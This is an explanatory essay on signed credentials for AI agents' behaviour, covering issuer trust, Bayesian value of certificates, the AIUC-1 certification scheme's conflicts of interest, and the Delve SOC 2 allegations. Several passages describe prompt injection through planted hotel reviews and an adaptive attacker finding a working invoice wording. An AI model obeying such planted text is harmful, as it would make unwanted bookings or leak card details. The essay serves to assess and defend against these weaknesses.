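# Which issuers to trust for claims about how an AI agent behaves

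## What a signed claim proves and what it leaves to trust

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or running code, with limited human direction. Agents increasingly deal with websites, companies and other agents that have no prior information about them. Researchers have proposed that agents carry credentials to supply some of that information. A credential is a digitally signed file in which an issuer makes claims about a named subject, here the agent. Some claims concern identity, such as which company operates the agent. Others, called behavioural claims, describe what the agent does or does not do under specified conditions, for example that it deletes personal data after use or asks a person before spending money.

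The signature on a signed claim lets the recipient establish who made it. Whether the claim is true depends on what the issuer did before signing, which the recipient usually can't see.

A hotel-booking service might receive a request to reserve rooms from a customer's purchasing agent that it has never dealt with. The agent presents a credential in which a testing company states that the agent resists prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. This matters to the service because the agent will read room descriptions and guest reviews, some written by strangers. If a sentence hidden in a review can redirect the agent, the service may face unwanted bookings, disputed charges, or leaked card details. Its software has a few seconds to decide whether the credential is a reason to treat this agent differently from one without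 a credential.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

The usual vocabulary comes from *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. The issuer (the testing company in the example) makes claims and creates the credential. The holder (the purchasing agent) possesses the credential and presents it to the verifier (the booking service), which decides what to do. The holder is often the subject of the claims, but a parent may hold a child's credential, and a company could hold one for an agent it runs. Behavioural claims also involve an assessor, who tests or audits the agent and may be the issuer or a separate firm.

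The standard distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking that the credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. This includes checking the signature and, where the credential has a status entry, whether the issuer has withdrawn it. As Sporny and colleagues caution, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Validation means deciding whether a claim from this issuer is good enough for the use at hand. The standard has detailed rules for verification but leaves validation to each verifier's policy, so a booking service could implement the whole standard correctly and still have no basis for choosing among issuers.

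### How a digital signature works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the signature methods for federal computer systems in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Under the standard, each signatory has a pair of keys, which are in effect long, mathematically linked numbers. The signatory keeps the private key secret and can publish the public key.

To sign a file, the issuer's software typically runs a hash function that condenses the file into a short string, the digest. In practice, any change to the file produces a different digest. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the issuer's private key, and sends the signature with the file. The verifier's software computes its own digest of the file it received and uses the issuer's public key to check whether the signature matches that digest. Only someone with the private key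 could have produced a matching signature.

NIST's summary page *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances that a valid signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. These assurances cover only the file's history, so they hold however a purchasing agent behaves when it reads a hostile review. Both fail if someone steals the issuer's private key. The verifier also needs to know that the public key really belongs to the issuer, which web certificates address for websites.

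The recipient of a signed claim can also show it to a third party as evidence that the signatory made it, and the signatory cannot easily deny that later. An issuer that signs false claims therefore leaves proof that it made them. This may help a customer or a court after the harm, and it gives a careful issuer some reason to stay careful, but it offers little help to the booking service when it has to decide.

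### A sample agent credential

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which agents authenticate one another. It includes an example credential that describes an agent's abilities using scores from AgentBench, a set of test tasks for agents built on language models.

| Field | Printed value | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Verifiable credential; agent capability credential | Tells software what kind of file to expect |
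| Name and description | "Agent Capability Assessment", with a line on planning and tool use | A label for human readers |
| Subject | An identifier beginning "did:agent" | Names the agent and leads to its public keys |
| Rating system and version | AgentBench v0.2 (Comprehensive), v0.2.1 | Identifies the test |
| Rating value | 0.785 out of 1.000 | The overall score |
| Dimension scores | Planning 0.82; web-shop tool use 0.75; operating-system tasks 0.68; lateral thinking 0.89 | The score by type of task |
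| Report link | A web address | Leads to the full test report |
| Dataset hash | A digest beginning "e3b0c44" | Lets the verifier check that it has the same test data |

The overall score of 0.785 is the plain average of the four dimension scores, so the 0.68 for operating-system tasks matters more to a service that lets agents run commands on its machines. The dataset hash starts with the same digits that this hash function gives for an empty file. It is presumably a placeholder, but it shows that a field can be correctly formatted with no content behind it.

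The printed example has no issuer, dates or signature. The web standard requires an issuer field and some means of securing the file, but start and end dates are optional. In the paper's protocol, the issuer signs each credential and the verifier checks that it has not expired, so the example is best read as only the body of a credential. The booking service first needs the missing issuer, dates and signature. The body would not settle its question either, because every score measures ability, and an agent may plan well, use tools well and still obey a planted instruction.

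When two agents meet under this system, the verifier sends a random number. The other agent returns its credentials with that number, signed with its own private key, which prevents anyone from replaying an old exchange. The verifier looks up the agent's public key and checks the signatures. It then confirms that the credential names this agent and has not expired, and that the issuer is on the verifier's "trusted issuer list". Xu and colleagues also provide live checks, such as asking the agent to summarise a text, fetch the date and compute a hash. These show that the agent is running and its tools work.

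This procedure takes the list of trusted issuers as given. Issuers must test the agent's claimed model by looking for a watermark in its output, send trial queries to its tools, and run benchmarks. For compliance claims, such as respect for data protection rules, the paper specifies issuers with "the appropriate qualifications". Its security analysis assumes that issuers do all this correctly, so it doesn't cover an issuer that signs without testing.

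### Four conditions for relying on a credential

An earlier proposal is more explicit about this gap. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, consider an ID that accompanies an instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, and that can contain certifications and test results. They set out four conditions that must hold before the recipient can trust the ID to be accurate:

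1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The claimed author is the real author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The recipient trusts the author.

An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID in transit, which encrypted connections largely prevent. An attacker can break the second by forging an ID in someone else's name, which digital signatures defend against. The third fails when someone attaches a genuine ID to the wrong agent, for example by copying the credential of a well-tested purchasing agent and presenting it with an untested agent. The defence is binding, which links a credential to the particular agent, version and configuration it describes.

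Binding is the least mature of these defences. According to figures cited by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A shared key cannot distinguish one agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues argue that even when each agent has its own key, current methods authenticate a container, such as a token or certificate, and do not establish which model and instructions are operating inside it.

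Chan and colleagues set aside the fourth condition, citing limited space and the complexity of the social questions. They also set aside whether an ID's contents are accurate, which they rightly treat as a separate matter, since even an author everyone trusts can make mistakes. These two omitted questions make up most of the booking service's problem. It can buy software to check signatures, but no comparable product would give it a reason to believe the testing company.

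### What a certificate can reasonably claim

A year later, several of the same researchers took up certification directly. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about agents, where revocation means withdrawing a certificate before it expires. They suggest four kinds of claim that a certificate could include:

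- which tools the agent can access
- how capable the agent is, taking into account changes made after its initial training
- how much autonomy it has authority to exercise
- how it handles sensitive information, for example whether it deletes such information from memory after use.

These claims differ in how much the verifier must take on trust. An issuer can read a list of tools from the agent's configuration, although the operator may change the list the next day. The level of authorised autonomy depends partly on the operator's rules. Capability is harder to certify, because the issuer would probably have to study logs of the agent's behaviour to account for later changes, and those logs may contain private material. Deletion is perhaps the hardest claim for the counterparty to check, because they can't see whether the agent has erased a passport number or kept it.

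Sometimes the counterparty needs no certificate. Chan and colleagues give the example of a customer who can test the code an agent writes without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. Likewise, the booking service can confirm a payment before it releases a room, or cap the value of a first booking. It needs an issuer only for properties it cannot check itself in time, such as resistance to prompt injection.

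The 2025 paper also proposes, as a minimum rule, that an issuer certify only those properties of an agent that it can practically establish with current science. It gives a useful bound on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint as an example of a claim that may fail this test. In the hotel example, the rule disqualifies "resists prompt injection" because the phrase sets no limit on time, attack or configuration. A narrower claim could pass, such as that a named version of the agent, with named tools, followed planted instructions in 3 of 500 attempts from a named test set in a given week.

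An issuer can also narrow the claim by certifying an event instead of a tendency. In a scenario from the 2024 paper, a trusted third-party auditor reads the agent's interaction history during the session, looks for injected instructions, and adds a certification to the ID if it finds none. The auditor can check a claim like "Nobody has injected this agent so far today" against a log. However, this reduces privacy because the auditor sees the whole history, and the check doesn't cover anything the agent reads afterwards.

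Chan and colleagues leave the main questions about issuers open. They ask who should make each kind of claim, when an issuer should revoke a certificate, what oversight or transparency issuers should be subject to, and what recourse should exist when a certificate contains a mistake.

### How much a certificate is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of issuer matters. Suppose 100 agents approach the booking service, all of which have applied for a certificate. Eighty of them are safe, meaning they resist prompt injection to the standard the service needs. A rigorous issuer passes 95% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. A lax issuer passes 99% of safe agents and 90% of unsafe ones. The counts below are averages, so some are fractions.

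| | Safe agents certified | Unsafe agents certified | All certificates | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous issuer | 76 | 2 | 78 | 97% |
| Lax issuer | 79.2 | 18 | 97.2 | 81% |

Without a certificate, the service would already expect 80% of agents to be safe. The lax issuer's certificate raises that by just over one percentage point. Its weakness is almost entirely in false passes, which are favourable claims about agents that lack the claimed property. It gives 18 of these, while the rigorous issuer gives 2. It does slightly better than the rigorous issuer on safe agents, so its honest customers have no reason to complain.

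The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the share of applicants that are safe, *s* the share of safe agents that the issuer passes, and *f* the share of unsafe agents that it passes. Then:

P(safe, given a certificate) = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The same rule is easier to use as odds. The odds that an agent is safe start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and a certificate multiplies them by *s*/*f*. That ratio is 9.5 for the rigorous issuer, which raises the odds to 38 to 1, and 1.1 for the lax issuer, which raises them to 4.4 to 1. An issuer that passes everyone has a ratio of exactly 1, so its certificate doesn't change the odds, however good the cryptography.

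Suppose also that the service earns 10 euros on a booking by a safe agent and loses 100 on a booking by an unsafe one. It should then accept an agent only if the chance that the agent is safe exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. The rigorous certificate raises the chance above that threshold. With the lax certificate, the service should still refuse the booking or add its own safeguards, as it would with no certificate.

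The result also depends on who applies. If only 50 of the 100 agents were safe, about 90% of the rigorous issuer's certificates would be right, compared with 52% of the lax issuer's. In practice the two issuers may draw different applicants, because an operator who expects to fail a hard test has a reason to seek an easy one, a problem known as adverse selection. If only 60% of the lax issuer's applicants were safe, 62% of its certificates would be right, and the service should treat the certificate as a mild warning.

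The signature check does not reveal *s* or *f*. The sample credential has no field for them, and an issuer may not know its own false-pass rate. Learning it takes a re-check, in which someone other than the first assessor repeats the assessment on a sample.

### Three ways a claim can fail

A false behavioural claim can reach the booking service with a valid signature, a current date and the right agent's identifier. The error can arise in three places.

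**The issuer is dishonest or careless.** It may sign without testing, ignore the test result, or lower its standard to keep a paying client. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be incompetent, captured by those they certify, or do no useful checking. They report that this last problem occurred with TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites. They suggest oversight of certifiers and disclosure of how they work. In the formula, *f* rises towards *s* without anyone outside the issuer seeing it.

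**The test does not measure the property.** An honest issuer can carefully test the wrong thing, or test the right thing too little. Suppose an agent resists all 200 planted instructions in a test. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this estimate holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can write new ones. The 2024 paper notes that it can be hard to assess how far evaluation results apply outside the setting that produced them. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so an agent that resists an attack once may not resist it the next time.

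**The agent in use may differ from the agent tested.** The operator may have switched to a newer model, rewritten the agent's instructions or connected another tool, without intending to deceive anyone. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its system card, the document that describes the model's properties and tests, since the first release. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to write a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would catch a swapped model if the hash is accurate. But the booking service cannot inspect a model that runs on someone else's computer, so without special hardware it would have to take another party's word for the hash as well.

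## AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents

The booking service could already receive a certificate from a company that tests agents. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, and a vendor whose agent meets it gets a certificate to show customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC's founders came from the AI developer Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI safety organisations. The accounting firm KPMG, which has a certified agent, lists Cursor, Lovable and Harvey among the other certificate holders.

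AIUC described the scheme in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The filing describes each party's role and attaches the standard's requirements as released on 15 July 2026.

### From application to renewal

A vendor first says which agent it wants certified. Sensiba, one of the scheme's audit firms, starts by defining the product or agent and reviewing its architecture. The vendor and auditor then complete a questionnaire that determines which requirements apply. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists the main considerations as the agent's capabilities, its architecture and "organizational ambition". An internal agent with little access to data has fewer requirements to meet than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive records, so two AIUC-1 certificates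 can cover different requirements.

The auditor, a firm that AIUC has approved, collects the evidence. Sensiba reports that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI, a British certification body, says its part is to audit governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. Each test scenario is a scripted attempt to make the agent misbehave, such as an instruction planted in a document or a request designed to extract private data. Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC approved, says there are thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents, and Mindgard puts the number at more than 5,000. Mindgard also says human testers typically try attacks that a script cannot, such as misleading the agent over several steps.

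An agent can also undergo fewer tests. KPMG's certified agent interviews the firm's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. CFO Dive reports that it went through more than 900 tests, which covered prompt injection, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other risks. A KPMG principal said the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities, which leaves open whether they found minor ones. She also said the certificate does not eliminate risk.

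AIUC reviews the auditor's material and its own results, then issues the certificate. CompliancePoint estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may finish in five to ten weeks. The certificate lasts twelve months if technical tests take place at least every three months, and a new audit follows. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026, it changed dozens of requirements and added a set for voice agents.

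An agent can change a lot in the three months between tests. AIUC's filing lists changes that should prompt a financial institution to reassess an agent, including a new model version, a rewritten system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and an added tool. AIUC's own standard leaves much of this reassessment to the vendor. Under requirement C002, the vendor must run internal tests before deploying a change that needs formal review, but the vendor decides which changes need it. If the operator of the purchasing agent switched models the day after a quarterly test, the booking service might deal with the new model for weeks with only the operator's own check to rely on.

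### Which requirements rest on tests

The standard has six domains. AIUC names six requirements that call for an outside test of the agent's behaviour. The counts for the first three domains below come from the July 2026 text, and those for the last three from CompliancePoint's earlier list.

| Domain | Requirements | Typical content | Outside tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Data policies, access limits, leak prevention | None named |
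| B. Security | 10 | Input filters, access rights, attack detection | Resistance to attack, including prompt injection (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Risk categories, safeguards on outputs, monitoring | Harmful outputs (C010), out-of-scope outputs (C011), risks the customer defines (C012) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Limits on hallucinations and on tool use | Hallucinations (D002), tool calls (D004) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Failure plans, change approvals, logs, disclosures | None named |
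| F. Society | 2 | Guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | None named |

Most of the other requirements are for a document or a safeguard. AIUC's filing uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund to show how the types of evidence fit together. The vendor supplies a log of the agent's tool calls, the limits on its transactions, and the configuration that lists its approved tools. The tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, read restricted data or take decisions outside its scope. The configuration proves that somebody set a limit, but only these attempts, or logs of similar ones, can show the auditor whether the agent keeps to it when a customer argues.

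The certificate supports some claims about the booking service better than others. Resistance to prompt injection falls under B001, so there should be test results behind it. For deletion of a guest's passport number, A001 requires the vendor to establish and communicate a policy covering how long it keeps data, and A002 requires a policy on deleting outputs. Even with a clear policy, a software fault could leave the passport number stored. An auditor who reads the logs may notice the fault, but none of the six outside tests checks for it.

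The society domain is even weaker. CompliancePoint lists two requirements for it, and both let the vendor "implement or document" guardrails, so a document can be enough. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing supports the safety and society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy requirements in both. His warning applies more to society than to safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for outside tests every quarter.

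Even those three requirements do not state a pass mark. C010, for instance, requires the vendor to appoint expert third parties to evaluate how well the agent resists producing harmful outputs. AIUC may apply a threshold when it grades the results, but a verifier who knows only that the agent met C010 does not know how often it produced harmful outputs during the evaluation.

### What a clean test result establishes

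The best possible result would be no failures in 3,000 scenarios. If the agent fails a fraction *p* of such attacks, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.1%, so this result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The limit for *n* clean trials is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

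| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |

An agent with a million uses a day could thus pass 3,000 trials and still fail about 1,000 times a day, if every use exposed it to an attack like those in the test. If one use in a hundred did, it would fail about ten times a day. The total number of tests can also overstate the evidence about any one kind of failure. KPMG's 900 tests covered several kinds. If 200 of them had been prompt injections, the first row of the table would apply to that risk, even if the agent had passed every test.

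The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Mindgard cautions that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack, such as one planted instruction translated into several languages. If 3,000 scenarios consisted of 60 techniques with 50 variants each, and an agent that resisted one variant always resisted the other 49, the test would in effect have 60 trials, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 4.9%. Real variants are less alike than that. If the correlation between variants of a technique were 0.2, the usual correction for clustered samples would leave about 280 effective trials and a limit of roughly 1%.

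Repairs cause a similar problem. It is good for a vendor to fix the weaknesses a test exposes and then retest, but if the retest uses the same scenarios, a clean result may show only that the vendor fixed those cases. The 3/*n* limit applies only when the scenarios played no part in the repairs.

A more basic problem is that the bound describes an average over the attacks in the test, and an attacker who adapts can do better than that average. Suppose the purchasing agent obeys any planted instruction written as a correction to an invoice, and one test scenario in 10,000 has this form. A run of 3,000 randomly drawn scenarios would miss the weakness about 74% of the time. But an attacker can try different wordings, see what the agent does, and keep what works. Once he finds the invoice wording, his success rate is close to 100%, and he can plant the same sentence in a thousand hotel reviews.

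Human testers who adapt like real attackers give a better picture of this risk. Their results are most useful when reported with the time, skill and access they had, since a percentage score on scripted scenarios is weak evidence of what a determined person can find. AIUC adds newly observed attacks to the scripts each quarter, but because the library draws on real incidents, an attack usually has to happen to someone before it is included.

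### One company in several roles

The scheme divides the work as follows.

| Role | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC, with advice from a consortium of corporate security leaders |
| Approves auditors | AIUC |
| Chooses the auditor | The vendor |
| Collects evidence and reports on it | The auditor |
| Tests the agent | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Designs and prices the insurance | AIUC |
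| Pays insurance claims | A licensed insurer; Mindgard names Beazley |

Zeltser makes three objections to this arrangement, the first of which concerns scope. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors can choose what to submit for assessment, including which tools and data flows. A travel company might certify an assistant that answers questions, then advertise the certificate to hotels that deal with its purchasing agent. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A corporate buyer can do this over several weeks of negotiation, but the booking service's software has only seconds. The standard's requirement B003 makes checking harder by having vendors limit the technical details they publish, in case attackers use them.

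His second objection is that the vendor picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be quick and undemanding. Schellman replies that it avoids conflicts of interest by acting only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but an assessor still wants to keep its clients. AIUC does check the firms it approves. Before Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation, AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. This shows that Sensiba can audit properly when watched. Re-checking a sample of its later audits would show whether it still does.

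A lenient auditor can do only limited damage, because the vendor cannot choose who runs the technical tests. The auditor can approve a poor retention policy, but AIUC will still test the agent with planted instructions.

Zeltser considers the third objection the most serious: AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. A demanding standard would shrink the market for certificates, and AIUC may lose a customer for both the certificate and the insurance if an agent fails a test. C010 calls for "expert third parties", and under the current scheme that third party is AIUC, which also decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC is independent of the vendor's engineers but has a financial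 interest in the outcome.

The scheme's participants have other ties. KPMG joined the consortium that helps shape the standard after being certified. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced at the same time that it had earned an AIUC-1 certificate and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. Such ties are common where the people who understand a technology also use it. They don't show that anyone lowered a standard, but they do mean that few participants would gain from announcing that a certificate was undeserved.

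Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and investors who relied on those ratings bore the losses. AIUC-1 has the same weakness, since the vendor pays for certification and the booking service bears much of the harm if an agent passes when it shouldn't. But a bond issuer could take its business to a rival agency, whereas a vendor that wants AIUC-1 has to go through AIUC. Vendors could shop around more easily if a less demanding certificate became popular, and Mindgard expects competing standards to appear.

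With a single tester, every certified agent may have the same weakness if AIUC's scenarios miss a type of attack. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board in a filing that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The filing also says that neither assurance nor certification should imply a guarantee of safety, which is more careful than some of the company's publicity. In Fieldguide's announcement two months earlier, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that "auditors can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy".

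### Insurance as a reason to be accurate

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify bad agents. If a certified agent causes a loss, AIUC loses money, which a rating agency did not. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports the general idea. It argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

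Whether this applies to AIUC depends on whose money is at risk. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is an underwriting agent, not a licensed insurer. It designs the cover, sets the price and signs up customers for an insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on each premium and may earn a further commission if losses across all the policies stay low. Mindgard's account is second-hand, and it sells a competing kind of reassurance. If the account is right, though, the insurer loses much more from a bad certificate than AIUC, which loses only some income.

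In a hypothetical case, certifying an unsafe AI agent would bring AIUC $50,000 in fees and commission, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim. A company that paid claims from its own capital would expect to lose $100,000, twice what it earned, and should refuse the certificate. An underwriting agent doesn't pay the claim. If the claim cost it a $200,000 bonus for low losses, its expected loss would be $10,000, and it would expect to gain $40,000 by issuing the certificate. The insurer might also end the arrangement after a large claim, but that threat would make refusal the better choice only if AIUC valued the future business at more than $800,000.

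The founders' argument is therefore strongest if the insurer does some independent checking of AIUC. An insurer with millions at risk has good reason to examine AIUC's tests, compare insurance claims with test scores, and demand changes when certified agents cause losses.

The incentive also applies only to losses that a policy covers. Mindgard describes insurance as optional after certification, so an agent can be certified without being insured, and its failures then cost neither AIUC nor the insurer anything directly. If there is a policy, the insurer loses no more than the policy limit, and the policy may cover the vendor's own losses but not harm to others. If a planted review causes the purchasing agent to make 40 false bookings, the hotel's loss gives the insurer a reason to be careful only if the hotel can claim against the vendor and the policy covers that liability.

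Mindgard names the voice-AI company ElevenLabs as the buyer of the first policy. Neither Zeltser's critique nor the Schellman and Fieldguide announcements state how much insurance AIUC has sold or whether it covers third parties. A verifier that wants to count insurance in a certificate's favour should ask what the policy's limit and exclusions are and whether it pays people outside the contract. Without knowing those terms, the booking service has no basis for expecting compensation.

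### Passes without a failure count

The multiplier *s*/*f* from the earlier example depends on how many unsafe agents the issuer passes, which readers can't work out from a list of certified companies. The announcements by Schellman, Fieldguide and Sensiba report new certificates and accreditations, but not how many vendors applied, failed or withdrew, or how many certificates AIUC has revoked.

AIUC recommended that the Financial Stability Board's report include an example of a deployment that an institution restricted, delayed or rejected because the evidence was insufficient. AIUC did not submit a case study of its own.

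A failure rate would still need careful interpretation. Mindgard advises vendors to test continuously so that they can find and fix failures privately before the quarterly test. If nearly everyone passes, the applicants may be well prepared or the tests may be easy. Data on insured losses among certified agents would help to tell which, as would a retest by someone with no stake in the result.

It is also unclear what happens after a failed retest. According to Mindgard, AIUC does not publicly document any repair or grace period. The booking service could therefore see a certificate still within its twelve months while the vendor works on a serious fault. In its filing, AIUC suggests that an institution's assurance record state whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. With a similar public, machine-readable record for AIUC-1 certificates, the service could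 check a certificate's status before accepting a booking.

### The accountants' institute joins

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American institute of certified public accountants, which has much more experience of audits. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports a joint offering, which the two organisations describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

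The partnership could strengthen the scheme's auditing. *A new frontier*, an article in the institute's own Journal of Accountancy, argues that accountants suit this work because a strict licensing regime oversees their objectivity and independence. An accountant who signs a careless report risks professional discipline as well as the loss of AIUC's approval. However, Schellman and Sensiba were accounting firms before the partnership, so some AIUC-1 audits had this protection from the start.

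An accountant's independence from the vendor also doesn't separate AIUC's own roles. On 4 November, about two weeks after news of the joint offering, Sensiba still described AIUC as the body that accredits auditors and conducts the technical evaluations. AIUC therefore still ran the tests of behaviour, which matter most to the booking service, while having a commercial interest in the certificate. The SOC 2 part again has the problem that the vendor chooses its auditor, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports.

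## Delve and the SOC 2 reports alleged to be fabricated

In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies through security audits, of fabricating SOC 2 reports. Delve denies the accusation. SOC 2 reports cover a company's security controls, not how an AI agent behaves. The case is relevant to agent credentials because it shows how outsiders can come to doubt a signed report from a nominally independent auditor, and how far they can check those doubts.

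### What a SOC 2 report is

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a cloud provider protects the data that other companies hand to it. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that the report is an examination, not a certification. The examination offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and state law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to perform it. It can cover any combination of five criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

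A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The audited company writes the description of its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the overall opinion and, in a Type II report, the test and result for each control. Wording shared between reports is therefore much weaker evidence of fabrication in the company's part than in the auditor's.

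Corporate buyers often demand a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, everyone tends to relax and move on once the vendor provides one. A report on the company behind the purchasing agent might show that few employees can read card numbers, but it would not show whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a hotel review.

This demand has created a market for software that organises the evidence. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy a month before the accusations, counted dozens of vendors. Most are not CPA firms and cannot sign reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms that do. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that in the worst cases, any five reports were identical apart from the client's logo. The article did not name Delve.

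### From the leaked spreadsheet to the split with Y Combinator

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, backed the company, which used speed as its selling point and reached a valuation of $300 million.

In late December 2025, an unknown sender told hundreds of Delve's customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their confidential audit reports, and that Delve had written those reports itself. Kaushik replied to customers within days. According to the copy of his email in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), he admitted that human error had exposed a document with customer information and links to draft audit reports, but he called the other claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

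The anonymous group published its analysis in March under the pseudonym DeepDelver. It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, supplied ready-made evidence of events that never took place, and used audit firms that signed without checking. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve responded that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It added that customers can choose their auditors.

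More material came from an alleged whistleblower at the end of March. Development Corporate, a consultancy, describes a recording in which Kaushik asks a colleague whether Accorp, the audit firm on most of the drafts, looks at Delve's platform at all. The recording is unverified, and the question alone would not show what Accorp did.

The Tech reported that on 3 April the founders called the source "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve also said its own investigation had found a breach by someone posing as a customer. A breach could explain how outsiders obtained the material, but it would not show whether auditors did their work.

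Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar described the split as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message, reportedly from Y Combinator's chief executive, saying the investor asked Delve to leave. Kaushik then apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth, but did not admit fabrication, and offered customers free re-audits and a new network of auditors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced moves to rival platforms.

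The AICPA says in an undated notice that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to refer unlicensed firms to state boards. The notice contains no finding. The Tech and IANS, both writing within weeks of the analysis, reported no charge, lawsuit or ruling against Delve.

### The same sentences in hundreds of reports

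The leaked folder held 575 files. DeepDelver set aside 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard, which left 494 SOC 2 reports. One stock sentence about device-scanning software appeared in 493 of them, and another sentence, which had a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

These figures, which news reports repeated, are weaker evidence than they look. The sentences come from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to supply and may base on a template from its software vendor. The 494 files also include test entries filled with random letters and multiple drafts for some customers, so they represent fewer than 494 companies.

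The auditor's part is harder to explain, because all 259 Type II reports gave the same results, including the same reason why the auditor could not test certain controls. According to the reports, no customer had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff or lost a client during the period. One result omitted the same word in every report: "because there no security incidents reported during the engagement".

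A rough calculation shows which of these coincidences are believable. Suppose each company had a 90% chance of losing no clients during the period. The chance that all 259 lost none would be about 1 in 700 billion, or about 1 in 7 million if the files covered only 150 distinct companies. If each company's chance were 99%, however, the chance for all 259 would be about 7%. Small start-ups might well go a few months without a reportable security incident, but it is much less likely that none of them lost a client.

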